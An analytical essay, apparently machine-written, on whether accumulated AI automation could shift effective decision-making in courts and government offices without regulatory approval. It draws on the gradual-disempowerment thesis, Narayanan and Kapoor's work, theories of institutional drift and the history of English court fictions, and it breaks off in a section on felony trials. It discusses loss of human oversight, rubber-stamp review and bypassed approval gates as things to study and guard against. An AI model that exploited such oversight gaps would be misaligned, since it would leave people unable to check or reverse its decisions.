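# Can institutions be transformed by accumulated automation that no regulator approved?

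## The question and how history can test it

Public institutions act through people the law designates. A judge passes sentence, a caseworker grants or refuses a benefit, and a registrar records who owns a house. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now prepare many of these decisions. Some people expect the law to control this development, because a new practice in a court or government office often needs permission first. An approval gate is any body or rule that must permit a practice before anyone may use it, such as a licensing authority, a statute or a court's rule on evidence. Regulatory gatekeeping means relying on approval gates to control which changes to an institution may happen.

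Regulators can review a change in advance if it is proposed all at once and openly described, but it is less clear what they can do about a change made in small steps that each look like the addition of ordinary office equipment. Some researchers worry that such changes could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people bit by bit and humans lose influence over society without any sudden takeover. Others think that law and organisational habit will slow the adoption of AI where the stakes are high and leave people in control.

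### Two accounts of what keeps people in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to function. Citizens have explicit influence, such as voting, and implicit influence, which comes from the government's need for people to pay taxes, serve in the army and fill its offices. That need gives the government reasons to educate them and keep their goodwill. The paper illustrates this with rentier states, which live on oil or other outside revenue, and so depend less on their taxpayers and can act more independently of them.

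The same reasoning applies to courts and ministries. Officials apply even rigidly worded laws with discretion, and a soldier or police officer can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues regard this human presence at every level as the main thing that ties institutions to human needs, whatever their formal structure. If software replaces the staff, the tie weakens even if no law changes. They note that AI already helps to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and that it might come to draft legislation, interpret it and decide cases. The law could then become too complex for people to deal with unaided.

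In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, the public might well be pleased, because crime and petty corruption fall and elections continue. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is, and people only "nominally maintain sovereignty". Oversight boards still exist, but they struggle to control the systems that carry out policy and may need one AI system to review another's output.

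This can happen without anyone planning it. Governments adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than staff in the long run, and because software under proper control does not take bribes or build a power base. Kulveit and colleagues list rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they call such limits mostly stopgaps. The rules give up part of the gain from automation, and the incentive to get around them grows with that gain.

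This is an argument about mechanisms. The paper's three paragraphs on the legal system mostly describe what is conceivable, and the paper lists historical analysis of earlier technological transitions among the work the field still needs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. They argue that a new AI method likewise changes little until somebody builds products on it and organisations change how they work to use them.

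Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption is slower where mistakes can hurt people, and they attribute the lag largely to safety. In earlier work they had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Regulation often enforces caution, and they cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act as examples. They predicted that slow adoption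 would remain the norm in high-stakes tasks.

The list of 50 uses shows only that new methods arrive late in sensitive decisions, not that people kept making those decisions. A short formula can decide a bail hearing as completely as a language model can, and according to the essay, such uses have spread.

The two sides are closer on human sign-off than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in requiring a person to approve every machine output. They write that this loses much of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, and automatic cut-offs like the trading curbs that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They object to laws that draw a single line between fully automated decisions and all others, because such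 laws discourage these intermediate designs. They also do not favour approval in advance as a general method for AI, because its risks are hard to establish before use. Their confidence rests on a wider set of restraints, including sector regulation, liability, market pressure and the slowness of organisations, and the two sides disagree about whether those restraints will hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a counter-example to their own argument. Regulators have held AI in aviation to existing safety standards, and the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Yet recommendation algorithms spread through social media under competitive pressure while regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by the century that transport has had to develop safety standards, and partly by how easily people can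 trace a harm to its cause. People can trace a crash to the vehicle, but even researchers still dispute the effects of a news feed. By that reasoning, a court or a benefits office looks uncomfortably like social media. When a machine drafts a wrong refusal and an official signs it, the harm is hard to trace because the refusal looks like any other on paper.

Later essays in the series kept the core of the claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the limits on AI's power outside the AI systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They accept that parts of the framework may need revision eventually; the first essay similarly made no prediction about what would follow the advanced AI it described. Narayanan (2026) made the condition more explicit in a conference keynote, *What will be left for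 us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities do. But they now say that institutions need "serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat existing organisations, professions and forms of governance as fixed. They give bans on AI legal advice as one example of resistance that blocks progress. If slow institutions are what limits the pace of transformation, however, reforms that help them adopt AI may also weaken that limit, and whether people stay in control will depend on how reformers carry out the changes.

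### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

Both accounts depend on a distinction the law rarely draws, between the formal decision-maker and the effective one. The formal decision-maker is the person or body the law names to make the decision. The effective decision-maker is the person, office or machine whose output settles the result in practice.

Suppose a judge hears disputes over unpaid rent. In the first year, her court buys a program that summarises the files. A year later the program also drafts her orders, and she rewrites about half of them. The court administration sends her more cases because she works so fast. By the fifth year she signs 300 drafts a month and changes two or three. The statute still requires the judge to decide, and her signature is on every order. If the statute also had a human-review requirement, a legal duty for a person to make or check a decision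 that a machine prepares, she could say that she meets it every day. The program has probably become the effective decision-maker, although she remains the formal one.

The "probably" is there because a count of altered drafts is not conclusive. An alteration that changes the outcome is an override, a human decision that departs from a machine's recommendation. A low override rate may mean that the drafts are good, in which case a careful judge would also sign nearly all of them. Or it may mean that the judge has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether she would also have signed a bad draft, such as one in which the program proposed the opposite order on the same tenant's file. Court records seldom show this, so experiments matter here as well as archives.

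### Four questions for a past case

The dispute becomes testable once it is broken into questions that a historical record can answer.

1. Did the effective decision-maker change? A judge who swaps a pen for a word processor has a new tool and the same power. The change has to move the point at which somebody, or something, settles the result.
2. Did the change come by small steps? A statute that abolishes a court and sets up a tribunal is a reform, and everyone can see it. Scholars of institutions have names for the quieter routes (layering, drift and conversion, besides outright displacement).
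3. Did anyone with the power to approve the whole approve it beforehand? Approval by a legislature or high court after a practice has become normal is late ratification, and it does not count as a yes. By then the choice is between accepting the practice and unsettling every case that relied on it.
4. Could anyone undo it? On paper a legislature can repeal almost anything. In practice reversal also takes trained staff, money and usable records, and an office may have lost all of these.

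If the answers to the first three questions are yes, yes and no, the case shows gatekeeping failing in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. The answer to the fourth bears on their most serious claim, that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. None of the questions is about whether the change was bad, because institutions have sometimes improved in ways that no legislature approved, and a good outcome doesn't show that gatekeeping worked.

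### Three ways approval can be missing

The change as a whole may have gone ahead without approval because none was required. The invented judge's court, for example, had no rule about drafting software. If the court did require approval for any system that recommends outcomes, the purchasing office could bypass that requirement by buying the program as word-processing software. Or the administration could properly approve each part, first the summaries, then the drafting, then the heavier caseload, without anyone asking whether a program should decide rent disputes.

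These failures call for different remedies. A legislature can require approval where no requirement exists, and inspectors can enforce a requirement that people evade. It is harder to fix a case where officials approve each part but nobody reviews the whole, because each official did the job correctly. Someone would need the job of reviewing the accumulated result and the power to reverse it. This failure also most closely matches the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe in their conclusion, where many smaller shifts add up as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives.

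### What routines without machines can show

Much of the relevant history concerns clerks, printed forms and office habits rather than machines. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a reason to include it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They class large AI models with bureaucracies and markets as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. On this view, a standard form resembles a drafting program because in both cases somebody exercises judgement once, in the design, and the result then governs thousands of files that the official who signs them may barely read.

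The parallel is close enough to test approval gates. If a legal system failed to detect that decisions had moved from judges to clerks because only the signature mattered legally, it will also fail to detect decisions moving from judges to software. Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly object in principle to historical evidence, since much of their own case rests on electricity and other past technologies.

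The old routines cannot show what happens once people leave the process. A clerk brings ordinary human experience to the work and can object, resign or talk to a newspaper. Clerks also need training and a salary, which limits how fast a routine can spread, whereas a court could run one program on every file it has. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that even the institutions that committed the worst abuses in history relied on people, which left people some influence over them. A case about clerks can therefore establish that formal authority outlasted effective authority, but not whether the outcome would be as tolerable with machines in the clerks' place. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and a reader who disagrees should give the older cases less weight.

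### Choosing cases fairly

The choice of cases could bias the answer. A sample made up only of institutions that changed without approval would show approval requirements failing every time, because it would leave out the cases where they prevented a change. A fair test also needs cases in which courts or governments kept a machine out, or removed it after years of use, as happened with lie detectors and voting computers. Somebody must have been pushing for the machine in those cases, because a rule against a device isn't tested if the court never had a reason to adopt it.

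Even a balanced set of cases can't show how often gates fail, because historians can study only episodes that left records, and a change that nobody noticed may have left none. A handful of cases can still establish that gates sometimes fail, and comparing them with cases where gates held can suggest why.

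## Theories of how institutions change without reform

Political scientists long explained institutional change mainly by shocks. In this account, a war or revolution replaces one set of rules with another, and little changes between shocks. This cannot explain how a court changes through a series of small purchases. Streeck and Thelen offered a typology of slower routes in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In the introduction, they complained that scholars tended to treat every change they observed as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going. Five years later, Mahoney and Thelen developed the typology into a predictive theory in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*.

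Their opening example is the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish the hereditary chamber, but Labour governments never did. Governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary members. By the early 2000s the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties. Parliament approved each step but never voted on the transformation as a whole.

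### Four modes of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change by what happens to the old rules and whether new ones appear. Displacement replaces the old rules with new ones. It can be abrupt, as in a revolution, or slow, as in China and Cuba, where state-controlled institutions eroded as more people moved to the market institutions competing with them. Layering keeps the old rules and adds new ones to them. A school system that adds vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools, but the vouchers may gradually undermine those schools and their local financing.

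In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change around them. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by neglecting to reassign parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities. In conversion, the wording also stays the same, but people use the rule for a new purpose. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers exploited ambiguities in the text to promote company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions and weakened them.

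These modes differ in how much approval they require. Replacing a statute requires going to the legislature. Layering requires, at most, approval for each addition. Drift and conversion can happen without any approval because nobody proposes a new text.

### Veto power and discretion

The theory predicts the mode of change from two conditions. The first is whether defenders of the existing arrangement have strong or weak power to veto change, either because a powerful actor can refuse it or because a proposal must pass many points where it can be blocked, such as an approval gate. The second is how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. For example, a law that pays benefits to people who are "actively seeking work" gives the official who handles the claim considerable room to decide who qualifies.

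| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto power** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto power** | Displacement | Conversion |

Where vetoes are weak, people who want change can replace a clear rule or reinterpret a vague one. Strong vetoes block both routes, but may not stop people from adding new arrangements alongside the old ones. Social Democrats across Europe, for example, have prevented conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary private ones. Vetoes also do little to prevent drift, because somebody has to update the rule or enforce it harder, and a veto can only block changes.

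Officials and courts can use their discretion to move a policy far from what the legislature approved. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it made the commission weak more or less by design, because the provision was so contested that it nearly failed. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, citing research by Robert Lieberman, describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

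### A court that nobody watches

The invented judge who hears rent disputes signs 300 machine-written drafts a month. Suppose that amending her court's statute takes a vote in two chambers and the consent of a judicial council. Suppose also that nobody observes her work, because few tenants appeal and the file contains only the signed order. She then has plenty of discretion in practice, even if the law leaves her little on paper. Her court therefore combines strong vetoes with high discretion, a combination that leads to drift according to the table.

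Mahoney and Thelen point out that rules depend on shared assumptions that are often only implicit. When the legislature gave these decisions to a judge, it did not need to require her to read the file, because nobody could write a reasoned order without reading it. A drafting program lets her issue the order without reading the file, so her signature no longer guarantees that a person thought about the case. This change requires only that the legislature leave the text of the law alone, which strong vetoes make likely.

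Where opponents can easily block reform but people have wide discretion in how they apply the rules, Mahoney and Thelen also expect to find "parasitic symbionts", people who depend on an institution they did not create and exploit it in ways that defeat its purpose. Their example comes from Ato Onoma's research on Kenya, where fraudsters used public trust in land documents to sell fake ones. Politicians neglected the problem and then adopted similar methods. The fraud depended on public trust in the documents, but its spread destroyed that trust.

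A court administration that uses software to clear its backlog commits no fraud, but it too depends on a document that people trust. Its orders need a judge's signature, because an unsigned order binds nobody. If the theory is right, the people who gain most from automated drafting will defend the statute that requires a judge to decide.

"Parasitic" may also be the wrong word for them, since Mahoney and Thelen describe a mutualistic kind of symbiont, who breaks the letter of a rule to serve its spirit. Whether the administration defeats the statute's purpose depends on what that purpose is. Good software may serve it well if the purpose is to give landlords and tenants prompt and correct orders, but software that nobody checks undermines it if the purpose is to make a person responsible for each order.

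Automation could also change the prediction, because a program can record every draft, every alteration and the time between opening a file and signing it. If an inspector or an appeal court reads those records, the judge loses much of her practical discretion. The table then predicts layering, perhaps as disclosure duties and review forms added to the old statute. If nobody reads them, the table still predicts drift. Some of the judge's discretion may by then have passed to whoever writes the program's templates, a role the theory does not treat separately.

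### Blocking reform to change results

The idea of drift owes much to Jacob Hacker's work on American social policy. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) argued that most US programmes had survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s but protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. Work had become less secure and families had changed, but the programmes had not kept up. Some of this drift was inadvertent, but opponents of the welfare state also found that they did not need to repeal a programme if they could block attempts to update it.

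His clearest example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to regulate workplace benefits, especially pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which also let them share less risk with other firms. They then only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which was relatively easy because of their lobbying strength, the complexity of the subject and the difficulty of passing any law. Meanwhile, the clause increasingly hampered states trying to reduce the number of uninsured people.

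Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, took Hacker's work as a warning to people on the left who were too confident that programmes such as Social Security would last. The many veto points in American politics make programmes extremely difficult to abolish, but they do not keep them effective.

The regulatory gates that stop people from changing a rule also stop the amendments that would preserve its effect. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, conclude that drift is most likely where politics is polarised, veto points are numerous and binding, and rules lack provisions for automatic updating. A minimum wage that is not linked to inflation loses value each year that legislators don't raise it, even if nobody deliberately blocks an increase. Linking it to inflation prevents this. A court statute could include a similar safeguard, such as a clause requiring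 new approval once judges sign more than a set share of drafts unaltered.

Drift also provokes resistance. According to Galvin and Hacker, the groups it harms adapt or fight back, and new groups form around the problems it causes. Because the old policy remains in force, they often have to settle for workarounds. Of the study's four main cases, health care and welfare eventually led to major legislation, while labour law and disability insurance did not. Galvin and Hacker chose the cases partly for that contrast, so the cases do not show how often drift ends in reform. Voters seldom lead the resistance, partly because campaigners have to persuade them that an update nobody made would have produced a better result. A tenant with a machine-drafted order would face the same difficulty, since she would have to argue that a judge who had read the file would have decided differently.

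The two-by-two table in Hacker's 2004 article differs in every cell from Mahoney and Thelen's, which they adapted from a later version of his. Hacker predicts conversion where a policy is hard to amend and leaves wide discretion, as in the case of the unobserved court. He expects drift where a policy is hard to amend and also hard to redirect from within.

The disagreement depends on what a veto can block. Mahoney and Thelen argue that strong vetoes make conversion difficult because they also apply to how people carry out a rule. That seems reasonable when officials act in public, but nobody can veto a practice they don't know about. For the unobserved court, Hacker's prediction therefore looks more plausible if somebody acts deliberately, for example if the administration tells judges that signing a draft counts as deciding. Mahoney and Thelen's looks more plausible if legislators simply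 fail to respond as drafting becomes easier.

Galvin and Hacker accept that drift and conversion often overlap, and *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) treats them together as "hidden faces" of institutional change. The difference still matters to historians, because deliberate reinterpretation may leave a memo or training manual in the archive, while neglect may leave no record.

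### Changing the law and keeping its words

The English jurist Henry Maine described something similar much earlier. In *Ancient Law* (1861), he defined a legal fiction as any assumption that conceals a change in a rule of law, "its letter remaining unchanged, its operation being modified". The definition covers the false statements of fact by which English courts took cases from one another, but Maine also applied it to English case law in general. While lawyers argue a case, everyone assumes that some existing rule covers it. Once the judgment appears in the law reports, the same people admit that it has modified the law.

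Maine's Roman example comes close to the distinction between formal and effective decision-makers. The Twelve Tables, Rome's early legal code, remained formally supreme. Leading lawyers, who were not judges, claimed only to explain the code, but in Maine's account their opinions constantly modified it and sometimes practically overruled it. They had been reshaping the law for generations before Augustus restricted the right to give binding opinions to a few of them.

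Maine also thought that legal fictions appealed to people because they satisfied a desire for improvement without offending a dislike of change. The veto tables leave out this motive. In them, people who want change keep the old wording because it is too hard to replace or because they can get what they want without replacing it. If Maine was right, old wording may survive even where amendment would be easy.

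Maine did not regard the use of legal fictions to conceal changes in the law as harmful in itself. He thought fictions had been invaluable in early societies, but that his own age should get rid of them because they made the law harder to understand and organize. He contrasted them with equity, a separate body of principles that openly overrides the older law, and with legislation, which takes its authority from an outside body and is the only one of the three that needs that body's approval. His argument rests on a learned reading of Roman and English law and on a Victorian scheme of social progress, so it is better evidence that such concealment can happen than that it belongs to any particular stage of history.

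### When institutions resist

Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, objects that theorists of gradual change have concentrated on how people reshape institutions and neglected how institutions restrain people. These theorists tend to discuss stable rules together with less visible drift or conversion, so they have trouble explaining a rule that keeps working as intended. Capoccia names two conditions under which institutions can block or slow change from below.

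One thing that makes institutions harder to reinterpret is the consistent use of the same cultural categories, meaning shared ways of classifying people or conduct, across connected laws. The longer and more consistently laws use a category, the more firmly the public accepts it, and the more judges and officials risk their reputations by reinterpreting it. Precedent and routine then reinforce the accepted interpretation, partly because following them saves work. Capoccia's example is post-war Germany, where the 1949 constitution, later statutes and court decisions all separate legitimate politics from activity that threatens the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The rules on parties, speech, assembly and public employment all use this distinction.

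The institution survived considerable strain. West Germany's political vetting of civil servants caused an international controversy that peaked in the 1970s, and the Constitutional Court upheld the practice in 1975. A 2001 request to ban the far-right National Democratic Party failed because the state had placed numerous informers inside the party, and a new request followed. Capoccia concludes that people can repeatedly break or dispute a rule without transforming the institution.

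Researchers can measure this kind of consistency. Capoccia describes an index by Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh that counts how many of nine connected policy areas, including censuses, marriage and education, use ethnic categories. Researchers could do a similar count for a court by checking whether the constitution, procedural code, appeal rules and judges' code of conduct each treat deciding a case as something a person does.

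The other condition is that the people in charge control the timing of reform. Public anger about an institution usually fades quickly, so they can promise action, appoint a committee and wait. After several financial scandals in the 2000s, French governments left executive pay to industry committees and self-regulation, and companies avoided substantial binding limits.

Neither condition gives much protection to the court in the example. A judge risks her reputation only if others can find out that she signs orders without reading the files. The wish to save work, which in Capoccia's account helps to keep judges loyal to precedent, would also encourage them to accept the software's drafts. Senior judges could use control over timing to delay the software, but once the court depends on it, administrators could use the same control to delay a return to human drafting. Capoccia's conditions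 are more likely to protect visible practices, such as the questioning of witnesses in open court, than work done in a judge's office.

### What would count against these theories

The theories identify possible mechanisms and give examples of each, but they cannot show how often each one operates. The theorists mostly chose cases to illustrate a change or, in Capoccia's article, resistance to one. Mahoney and Thelen accept that only the study of actual cases can test their argument. Drift is especially hard to document because researchers need evidence of something that people failed to do. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) write in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that Hacker's concept "sets a high bar for empirical scholarship".

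A scholar can also find a label for almost any outcome after the event, because there are four modes and two conflicting tables to choose from. Capoccia adds that whether a change counts as a transformation depends on what the observer thinks the institution's underlying logic is. Someone who thinks courts exist to settle disputes will see less change in the invented court than someone who thinks they exist to give people a hearing before another person.

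A fair test therefore needs predictions made in advance. Both tables imply that where rules are hard to amend and nobody observes the work, the official decision-maker will keep the role while someone or something else comes to make the decisions, and that any formal approval will follow the change. Evidence that judges with heavy caseloads and little scrutiny had kept doing the work themselves for decades, or that legislatures had usually voted on such shifts before they spread, would count against both tables.

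Capoccia's argument implies that approval requirements will hold best where a practice is visible and many connected rules give the human role the same meaning. His argument would be weakened if a machine took over a visible task despite such rules, or if courts kept a machine out of a task even though the rules were inconsistent and few people were watching.

The last prediction is that, as long as vetoes remain strong, the people who benefit from the change will defend the old wording against attempts to update it. If court administrations or software suppliers openly campaign to repeal the requirement that a judge decide, Mahoney and Thelen have misjudged who drives this kind of change.

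## Historical case studies: English courts before 1875

From the Middle Ages until 1875, three royal courts in London's Westminster Hall administered the common law, the part of English law that judges developed through their decisions. The Court of Common Pleas heard ordinary disputes between subjects, such as claims for debt. The King's Bench dealt with matters that concerned the Crown, including wrongs done by force, and the Exchequer began as a revenue court. By 1600 a plaintiff could take nearly any dispute over property, contract or injury to any of the three, although no statute had merged their work. The legal historian John Baker writes in *English Law Under Two Elizabeths* (2021) that the legal system had changed considerably in the century before Elizabeth I, mostly by "accretion or circumvention, without abolishing anything".

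The courts heard only approved kinds of claim. By long-standing rule, nobody could sue without an original writ, a royal order that the plaintiff bought from the Chancery and that fixed the kind of claim he was making. *The Forms of Action at Common Law* (Maitland, 1909) explains that royal officials could invent new writs fairly freely in the early thirteenth century, but later varied the old formulas only cautiously because Parliament was suspicious of anything that looked like legislation without its consent. A plaintiff whose complaint fitted none of the existing writs had no remedy.

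### The Bill of Middlesex

A creditor who wanted to recover an ordinary debt was supposed to buy a writ of debt from the Chancery and sue in the Common Pleas. The Chancery charged more for the writ on larger claims, from 6s. 8d. for £40 to £5 for £1,000. The King's Bench had no authority over such claims, but it could hear any kind of complaint, without an original writ, against anyone already its prisoner. Lawyers therefore looked for ways to make debtors its prisoners.

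At first, a plaintiff with several grievances bought a writ from the Chancery for a real trespass (a wrong done by force) and added his debt claim once the defendant was in custody. Later plaintiffs invented the trespass, and then they stopped buying the writ. The King's Bench sat in Middlesex and had kept its criminal jurisdiction over that county, so it could order the arrest itself if the plaintiff said the invented trespass had happened there. William Blackstone's *Of Process* (1768), a chapter of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, describes the resulting routine.

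1. The court issued a Bill of Middlesex, which ordered the sheriff of Middlesex to arrest the defendant for trespass.
2. If the defendant lived elsewhere, the court sent an order called a latitat (Latin for "he lurks") to the sheriff of his county, stating that he was hiding there. Lawyers eventually asked for the latitat straight away and merely pretended that a Bill of Middlesex had come before it.
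3. The defendant went to prison or gave bail. In either case the court treated him as being in the custody of its marshal, who kept its prison.
4. The plaintiff filed his real claim, for the debt, and dropped the trespass.

Chancery officials noticed that they were losing money, so they ordered some plaintiffs who had not paid for a writ to halt their cases in the King's Bench. But they issued few of these orders, and a plaintiff who then paid could carry on in the same court. The orders were meant to protect the Chancery's income and did little to protect the boundary between the courts. The business of the King's Bench grew about tenfold between 1560 and 1640.

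The judges profited directly, because litigants paid a fee at every stage of a case. *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (Klerman, 2007) reports that the Chief Justice of the King's Bench received £2,399 in fees in 1797 on top of a salary of £4,000. The court's other judges averaged £554 in fees on top of salaries of £2,400. Fees probably made up a larger share of judges' income in earlier centuries, though the figures for those years are less reliable. Court staff lived on fees too. John Fyneux, who presided over the King's Bench from 1495 to 1525, made his son-in-law chief clerk, and the family grew rich from the office over more than a century.

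Klerman argues that judges had a reason to please plaintiffs, who chose which court heard their case. He uses a small model to show that judges have this reason even where pleasing plaintiffs hurts the courts as a group. Suppose two courts split 100 cases a year evenly, and a rule favouring plaintiffs would discourage so many disputes that only 60 cases remained. If neither court adopted the rule, each would keep its 50 cases. But a court that adopted it alone would attract all 60, so both adopt it and end up with 30 each.

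Historians disagree about how much fees mattered. Adam Smith thought that competition had made the courts quicker and more impartial, while the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson scoffed at the idea that fees influenced judges. Klerman compared judicial decisions before and after Parliament began to take fees away from judges in 1799, and found results consistent with an earlier bias towards plaintiffs. These results support his account of the incentive, but they come from the end of the period, long after the Bill of Middlesex had become routine.

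Parliament addressed the practice in 1661 with *An Act for prevention of Vexations and Oppressions by Arrests*, which British History Online reproduces. In the preamble, it complained that officers had arrested many people on Bills of Middlesex, latitats and similar documents that gave no particular reason. Prisoners stayed in jail for long periods because bail was so high that few people dared to stand surety for them. Sometimes the named plaintiff did not even exist. Parliament did not ban the Bill of Middlesex, but it capped bail at £40 whenever the document did not state the true cause of the action.

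According to Blackstone, the cap nearly deprived the King's Bench of its jurisdiction over civil claims that involved no force, although Parliament had not intended this. The Bill of Middlesex mentioned only a trespass, so a creditor could no longer use it to hold a debtor to substantial bail. The court's officers responded by adding a clause, beginning with the Latin words *ac etiam* ("and also"), that required the defendant to answer for a debt of a stated amount as well as the trespass. The imaginary trespass gave the court its jurisdiction, and the real debt met the wording of the Act. The Common Pleas, whose fiction was that the defendant had broken into the plaintiff's land, copied the clause a few years later.

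The clause was partly an evasion, though it did let a debtor see what the plaintiff claimed, as Parliament had wanted. Creditors could demand high bail again, and the court kept its invented trespass. Parliament even raised money from the fiction. Another statute, reproduced by British History Online, imposed a duty of sixpence on each Bill of Middlesex and latitat, by name, where the claim reached forty shillings.

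The Uniformity of Process Act of 1832 formally replaced the old original writs for personal claims such as debt with a single new form. By then, the King's Bench had been using fictions to hear debt cases for roughly three centuries. Parliament removed the fiction but let the court keep hearing these cases. It had little choice, since by the eighteenth century, as Maitland puts it, the whole system would have fallen to pieces if lawyers had stopped maintaining its fictions.

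This case is a modest test of whether the effective decision-maker changed, because the power to decide moved from one group of royal judges to another and juries still tried disputed facts.

### Wager of law and Slade's Case

The way courts decided debt cases changed much more. A defendant sued for an unwritten debt in the Common Pleas could "wage his law". If he swore that he owed nothing and brought eleven people to swear in his support, he won, and nobody weighed the evidence. According to Maitland, this was because claims for debt were older than trial by jury and had kept the older method of proof.

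By the sixteenth century, a dishonest debtor could find people willing to swear for him. Legal History Miscellany's *Perjury, Wager of Law, and Debt in the Elizabethan Star Chamber* (2019) describes the "Knights of the Post", who were reputed to swear falsely. Edward Coke, the most prominent lawyer of the time, complained that "men's consciences grow so large" that private advantage led them to perjury. Some debtors still refused to use wager of law because people regarded it as a dishonest way to escape a debt.

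Creditors escaped the oath through a different kind of claim, assumpsit, Latin for "he undertook". Maitland traces it to fourteenth-century claims against people who had undertaken a task and caused harm by doing it badly, such as a surgeon who injured a patient through lack of skill. These were claims for an injury, and a jury tried them. In the fifteenth century, plaintiffs also sued people who had been careless in looking after the plaintiffs' goods. The courts gradually extended the claim to people who had promised to do something and then done nothing.

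The next step was to extend assumpsit to unpaid debts, since a debtor who breaks a promise to pay has also broken an undertaking. But this would deprive debtors of their right to answer the claim by oath, and Maitland thinks they could fairly object that the law of the land entitled them to it. For much of the sixteenth century, a creditor therefore had to prove a fresh promise to pay, separate from the original sale. The King's Bench came to accept assumpsit as a substitute for the old claim for debt, while the Common Pleas largely refused.

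In 1585 Parliament created a court called the Exchequer Chamber that could reverse judgments of the King's Bench. Common Pleas judges sat in it, and for a time it overturned King's Bench decisions on assumpsit.

The conflict was resolved after John Slade sued Humphrey Morley for £16, the price of a crop of wheat and rye. The jury found that Morley had bought the crop but had made no promise beyond the bargain, so the judges had to decide whether the sale alone was enough to support Slade's claim. Judges from the three courts debated the case over several years, and in 1602 the King's Bench ruled for Slade. It held that every contract still to be performed "imports in itself an assumpsit". A creditor no longer had to prove a second promise, so he could always choose the claim that went to a jury.

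It is uncertain how far the judges had agreed. Historians long relied on the report by Coke, who had argued the case for Slade. Baker warned in *New Light on Slade's Case* (1971) that they could not go on treating it as almost complete. Course notes from the Ames Foundation, a legal history body at Harvard, call the report "quite tendentious". Coke lists six points as settled, but it is doubtful that the judges settled all of them. The Common Pleas judges objected to the report for a while but went along with it in the 1610s. Coke had presided over their court from 1606 to 1613.

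The 1602 ruling in Slade's Case did not abolish wager of law. Baker notes fourteen examples in the King's Bench in the next term, though the procedure soon became rare. Defendants could still use it if a creditor made the mistake of bringing the old claim for debt. When a creditor did so in 1824, the court refused to help the defendant, even by telling him how many supporters he needed. He produced eleven, and the creditor withdrew. Parliament abolished wager of law in 1833.

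Under the new procedure, twelve jurors decided the case instead of the debtor, whose own oath had settled it under the old one. This benefited creditors and the King's Bench, which attracted their business.

Honest debtors lost some protection. A man who had repaid a loan in cash, with no witness or receipt, could no longer clear himself by oath, and he could not tell the jury his story because parties to a civil case could not give evidence. Klerman writes that people thought juries too ready to believe trumped-up claims. In 1677, 75 years after the ruling, Parliament responded with the Statute of Frauds, which made the most important kinds of unwritten contract unenforceable. The statute dealt with a side effect but did not abolish the obsolete oath.

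Even so, the change was an improvement in most respects. It replaced a test of the debtor's nerve with an inquiry into the facts. Baker credits it with making possible a unified law of contract and, before long, a law of restitution, which covers money that a person has no right to keep. No legislature had planned these benefits, which came from a claim originally designed for botched surgery and similar accidents.

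### Defence lawyers in felony trials

Felonies included murder, robbery and most thefts, and in principle a convicted felon faced death. Yet Baker notes that in Elizabethan felony trials no lawyer could represent the accused, and in practice none appeared for the prosecution either. The accused answered the witnesses in person. In a 1721 treatise, the lawyer William Hawkins defended the rule by arguing that an honest defence needed no skill, and that a guilty person's words and manner might help reveal the truth. If a point of law arose, the judge was supposed to protect the prisoner.

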